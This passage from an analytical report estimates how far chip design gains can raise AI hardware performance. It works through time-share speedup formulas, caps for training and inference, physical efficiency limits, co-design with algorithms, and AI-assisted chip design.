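**Memory design.** Ma and Patterson estimate that placing logic close to memory provides two to five times the bandwidth per watt, and the middle and high values assume the same gain per dollar. This assumption is generous, because bandwidth per dollar has grown slowly. The low value roughly equals one more improvement like the one from Blackwell to Rubin. Some of the gain would come from memory makers, so a forecast that projects bandwidth separately should leave this row out. The middle totals would then fall to 1.6 for training and 1.5 for general inference.

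### Why the gains do not multiply

Multiplying the gains from all four sources gives 3.6 with the middle values and 26 with the high ones. Both figures are too large, because faster arithmetic doesn't shorten the time a chip spends waiting for memory. Dally describes the underlying problem as a provisioning problem. A chip's designers have to fix its ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth, and any program that needs a different ratio leaves part of the chip idle.

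The speedup formula in *Defying Moore* handles this by dividing each share of the running time by its own gain:

**total gain = 1 ÷ (arithmetic share ÷ arithmetic gain + memory share ÷ memory gain + other share)**

The other share covers data exchange between chips and operations too small to keep a chip busy. For simplicity, we assume it doesn't improve.

In the study's measurements, training the language model BERT on an A100 spent 73% of its time on arithmetic, 17% on memory and 9% on small or irregular operations. Rounding these to 70%, 20% and 10% gives a middle total for training of:

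**1 ÷ (0.70/1.8 + 0.20/3.0 + 0.10) = 1 ÷ (0.39 + 0.07 + 0.10) ≈ 1.8**

Large training runs may gain less. *Defying Moore* cites a finding that perfect exchange of data between chips would improve performance by 10% to 40%, which implies that the exchange takes 9% to 29% of the time. Raising the other share to 25% lowers the middle total to 1.6.

For general inference, we assume that arithmetic takes 30% of the time, mostly while reading prompts, and memory access takes 60%, mostly while writing answers. An even split of 45% each would only lower the middle total from 2.1 to 2.0.

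A model that stays in service for a long time could run on a hard-wired chip like Taalas's HC1. This example assumes that GPUs still process the prompts, which take 30% of the time, and that the hard-wired chip does the rest at a half, a fifth or a twentieth of the cost. The first two ratios come from the HC1's estimated lead of 2 to 5 times over a well-utilised B200 in tokens per joule. The third comes from Taalas's claim that its system costs a twentieth as much to build.

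| Use | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.1 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| General inference | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| Inference on a fixed model | 1.6 | 3.3 | 11 |

The high totals stay far below 26 because part of the work doesn't improve. In the high case for general inference, that part takes up 10% of the original time but about half of the time left after the improvements. If designers also made it twice as fast, the total would rise from 4.9 to 6.4. They could probably achieve some of that speedup by using the silicon they save for faster links.

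Nvidia projects a much larger gain for some inference. It expects Rubin racks paired with racks of Groq chips to deliver up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt on trillion-parameter models. That is a maximum for a combined system, while the cap describes the average dollar spent on inference. Still, services that offer very fast answers may gain more than the table allows. Dally says Blackwell generates around 250 tokens per second for each user at the fast end, and that Nvidia hopes to reach 2,500 or even 5,000.

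### How many years of growth the cap is worth

Dividing the logarithm of a gain by the logarithm of an annual growth factor gives the number of years of growth that would match the gain. The table uses three annual growth rates from Epoch AI: 1.49-fold for performance per dollar, fivefold for training compute, and 2.5-fold for the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. The last column uses the fivefold rate for training and the 2.5-fold rate for inference.

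| Use | Gain (low / middle / high) | Years of growth in performance per dollar | Months of growth in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1.1 / 1.8 / 4.0 | 0.3 / 1.5 / 3.5 | 1 / 4 / 10 |
| General inference | 1.3 / 2.1 / 4.9 | 0.6 / 1.9 / 4.0 | 3 / 10 / 21 |
| Inference on a fixed model | 1.6 / 3.3 / 11 | 1.2 / 3.0 / 6.0 | 6 / 16 / 31 |

For training, even the high value brings a run of a given size forward by less than a year, because spending is growing so quickly. If spending slowed and compute grew only as fast as performance per dollar, the same gain would bring the run forward by three and a half years.

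### Entering the cap in a forecast

The gains will not all arrive at once, so a forecast needs a factor that starts at 1 and levels off at the cap:

**A(t) = A_max − (A_max − 1) × e^(−kt)**

*A_max* is the cap, *t* is the number of years since the baseline and *k* sets how fast *A* approaches the cap. At the start, the exponential and *A* both equal 1. As time passes, the exponential shrinks towards zero and *A* approaches *A_max*. Half of the remaining gain arrives every 0.69 ÷ *k* years, which is every three years if *k* is 0.23.

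The table uses the middle cap for training, 1.8, and this *k*. The bottom row multiplies *A(t)* by an illustrative 20% annual growth from everything other than design.

| Years after 2026 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A(t)* | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.40 | 1.55 | 1.72 | 1.79 |
| Performance per dollar | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 11 | 69 |

Performance per dollar grows 40% in the first year, about as fast as it did from 2023 to 2025. Growth then slows towards 20% as the design gains run out. If it stayed at 40% for ten years, performance per dollar would rise 28-fold instead of 11-fold, so a forecast that matches recent growth can still be far too high for the 2030s.

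The factor should multiply only a trend that excludes design gains. Epoch AI's trend of 49% a year already includes many of them, so multiplying it by the factor would count those gains twice.

### What physics allows

Physical limits on energy efficiency are much higher than the cap. CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips, and Epoch AI's 2023 study estimated how efficient CMOS processors could become by adding up the least energy that an operation can use in transistors and wires:

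**energy per operation = energy per switch × switches + wire capacitance × wire length × wires × voltage²**

A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors. Typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch at once, so an operation takes at least 30 switches. The study allowed for up to 3,000, since a chip also needs control circuits. It put the energy per switch between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules and the voltage between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. With values in the middle of every range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation, which allows roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. Epoch AI drew thousands of random combinations from these ranges and got a lower central estimate, 4.7 × 10¹⁵, because in any one combination the larger of the two energies makes up most of the total.

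Hashrate Index reports that Rubin draws about 1.8 or 2.3 kilowatts, depending on its power setting. Dividing its dense 4-bit rate by these figures gives 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ operations per joule, so the central estimate is 240 to 310 times higher. One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, which gives a range of about 50 to 1,500 times Rubin's efficiency.

Rubin is closer to the limit at 16 bits, with a factor of 130 to 170 left to gain, because shorter numbers help it less than they would help an ideal chip.

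These limits apply to the combined gain from transistors and design. If the total headroom is a factor of 240 and design contributes a factor of 4, for example, a factor of 60 is left for transistors. In Epoch AI's 2023 survey, the energy efficiency of AI chips doubled every three years. At that pace, Rubin's successors would take about 24 years to reach the central estimate. The limits therefore can't confirm a cap of 1.8 or 4, but they do make an additional thousandfold gain from design, which Carey allowed for in 2018, look very unlikely from today's baseline.

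The Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit, gives an even higher cap. It is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. If each of the 30 switches released only this much, a chip could do about 10¹⁹ operations per joule, more than half a million times Rubin's efficiency. Real transistors need 10 to 100 times as much energy per switch to store a bit reliably, and charging the wires takes more. The Landauer limit is therefore of no practical use for forecasting the next few decades.

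The same Epoch AI study allows a closer check on the arithmetic row of the cap. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need 4,800. Even if only a third of the chip serves 16-bit work, that is roughly ten times as many transistors as the multiplication requires. Reaching the cap's high value for arithmetic, 5.3, entirely through leaner circuits would mean removing about nine tenths of this excess, which isn't realistic because the rest of the chip includes the memory and wiring that keep the multipliers supplied with data. Even the first TPU, a very simple chip, used only 30% of its area for computation.

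Energy efficiency also limits price-performance, though only in the long run. An H100 that cost $30,000 used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Rubin costs its owner an estimated $3.57 an hour, including about 23 cents for the chip's own electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If everything except that electricity became free, a dollar would buy about 15 times as much computation. Any further gain would have to come from better efficiency or cheaper power.

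### One-off gains have kept coming

Each of the design gains behind the thousandfold rise that Merritt describes could happen only once, but together they looked like a steady trend. A forecaster in 2016 who capped design gains by listing their known sources might have missed most of the gains that followed.

Rubin partly supports this objection. Its dense 4-bit rate is 3.5 times Blackwell's, although its numbers are no shorter and it has only 1.6 times as many transistors. However, its 16-bit rate rose by a factor of 1.6, in line with the transistor count. The extra gain at 4 and 8 bits presumably came from devoting a larger share of the chip to short numbers, which Nvidia can't repeat indefinitely. Rubin also draws up to 2.3 times as much power as a B200. It costs 1.9 times as much per hour as a GB200, so its peak rate per dollar is 1.8 times as high, and part of that gain came from a newer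 manufacturing process.

When an audience member in Singapore doubted that progress could continue at the same pace, Dally conceded that "some of the easy things have been mined" and that the step after 4 bits would be harder. He still expected "a bunch of doublings". Nvidia has a commercial interest in that view, but Dally also knows of its unannounced designs.

A forecaster who takes the objection seriously can add a small chance of a new source of gains. If each year has a 5% chance of bringing an unforeseen doubling, the expected gain is 5% a year, or 1.6-fold over ten years. This raises the cap gradually but doesn't restore the old trend of doubling every two years, which would take an expected gain of 41% a year.

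### Algorithms change to suit the hardware

The argument that a calculation can be arranged on a chip in only finitely many ways applies only to a fixed calculation, and AI developers keep changing theirs. Dally recalls that the image classifier GoogLeNet beat an earlier network, VGG, with roughly a tenth of the operations. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reduced the arithmetic in its V3 language model with a new form of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. Chip designers also adapt their hardware to these changes. For example, Google based the network linking its eighth-generation TPUs on the communication needs of reasoning models and trillion-parameter training runs.

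This kind of joint design can produce gains well above the cap, but most of those gains belong in the separate term that forecasts usually have for algorithms. Suppose a new form of attention needs half as many operations and also keeps the chip's circuits busy 20% more of the time. The factor of 2 is an algorithmic gain, and only the factor of 1.2 counts towards the hardware cap.

Algorithmic gains are probably the larger of the two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year because of better hardware, better algorithms and economic forces such as competition. If hardware contributes a factor of 1.49, everything else contributes a factor of 3.4 to 6.7. A forecast of the price of a given ability would therefore need a far higher cap if it had no separate term for algorithms. When a forecast includes that term,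 co-design raises the hardware cap only a little.

Co-design can also hold hardware back. Researchers test their ideas on GPUs, so they may never fairly test an algorithm that would suit a very different chip. Asked about this "hardware lottery", Dally called it "a very good thing", since it leads people to develop algorithms that run well on Nvidia's chips. The lottery also makes another jump like the first TPU's less likely, because a new kind of chip has to run algorithms that people chose for the old kind.

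### AI systems help to design chips

Dally estimates that a new GPU takes 3,000 person-years to design. If AI did most of this work, designers could try many more ideas and companies could afford to design chips for smaller markets.

Google already uses AI in this way. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that AlphaChip has generated layouts for TPUs and for Google's data-centre CPUs. Current trends therefore already include some help from AI. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that another system, AlphaEvolve, proposed an unusual circuit that Google then built into its next TPUs. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes this as a simplification of one arithmetic circuit, so the effect on the whole chip may be small.

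AI agents have also designed complete chips. In August 2026, the start-up Architect Labs announced that its AI system had designed and verified an inference accelerator called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification by two engineers. According to the Chinese news report *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款* (凤凰网, 2026), Redwood runs on a rewirable chip at 250 MHz, and measurements on that chip suggest that a version in Samsung's 8 nm process would do 3.4 times as much work per joule as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, which uses the same process. The Jetson is a small computer for robots and similar devices, so the comparison provides little evidence about a lead over Rubin.

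Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports a similar result for a general-purpose processor called Frostbite. In tests before manufacture, it had 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple processor that executes instructions in order, and 3.83 times on 15 programs that the AI had not tuned. CPUs have much more overhead to remove than GPUs, so AI accelerators have less room for such gains.

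Agents are still unreliable on *AIChipBench* (2026), a standard test of whether they can write correct designs for parts of AI accelerators and improve existing ones. An improvement counts only if the design stays correct, runs at least 5% faster and uses at most 2% more logic. The overall score, out of 100, is the share of designs written correctly multiplied by the share of existing designs improved, so an agent that succeeded half the time at both would score 25. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 scored about 25, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored below 17.

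Better agents would mainly help design gains reach the cap sooner. If AI doubled *k* in the worked example, design gains after three years would rise from 1.4 to 1.6, but after twenty years they would still be about 1.8. AI could also raise the average cap for inference by making chips for a single model cheaper to design. If half of all inference moved to such chips, the middle cap would rise from 2.1 to 2.6. However, AI would not remove the cost of the new masks that factories need for each chip design.

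### Optical, analogue and other new devices

Epoch AI's energy limit applies only to conventional digital chips. It excludes optical connections, devices that compute inside the memory, and analogue circuits, which represent numbers by continuous quantities such as voltage. It also excludes reversible logic, which could avoid the Landauer limit by recovering the energy stored in a transistor instead of releasing it as heat.

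In their post for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Fuchs and Wentzlaff recommended research on such technologies because they did not expect specialised chips to make up for the end of Moore's law. They also suggested new types of memory and closer integration of chips within a package. Dally said in Singapore that computing without silicon was not yet competitive.

A new device would also have to speed up more than the arithmetic. With the time shares used for the cap, an optical multiplier that made arithmetic take no time would speed up training by 1 ÷ 0.30, or 3.3 times, and general inference by only 1.4 times. Making memory access instant would speed up general inference 2.5 times. A larger jump would need a device that improved both arithmetic and memory access, along with software and factories to support it.

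If such a device succeeded, the cap would no longer apply, because the list of remaining gains is based on chips like Rubin. A forecaster would then need a new baseline and a new *A_max*. Until then, new devices belong in a separate scenario with its own date and probability. For example, a 10% chance that a new device triples performance by 2035 raises expected performance for that year by a factor of 1.2. Neither outcome matches that average, so the forecast should show both.
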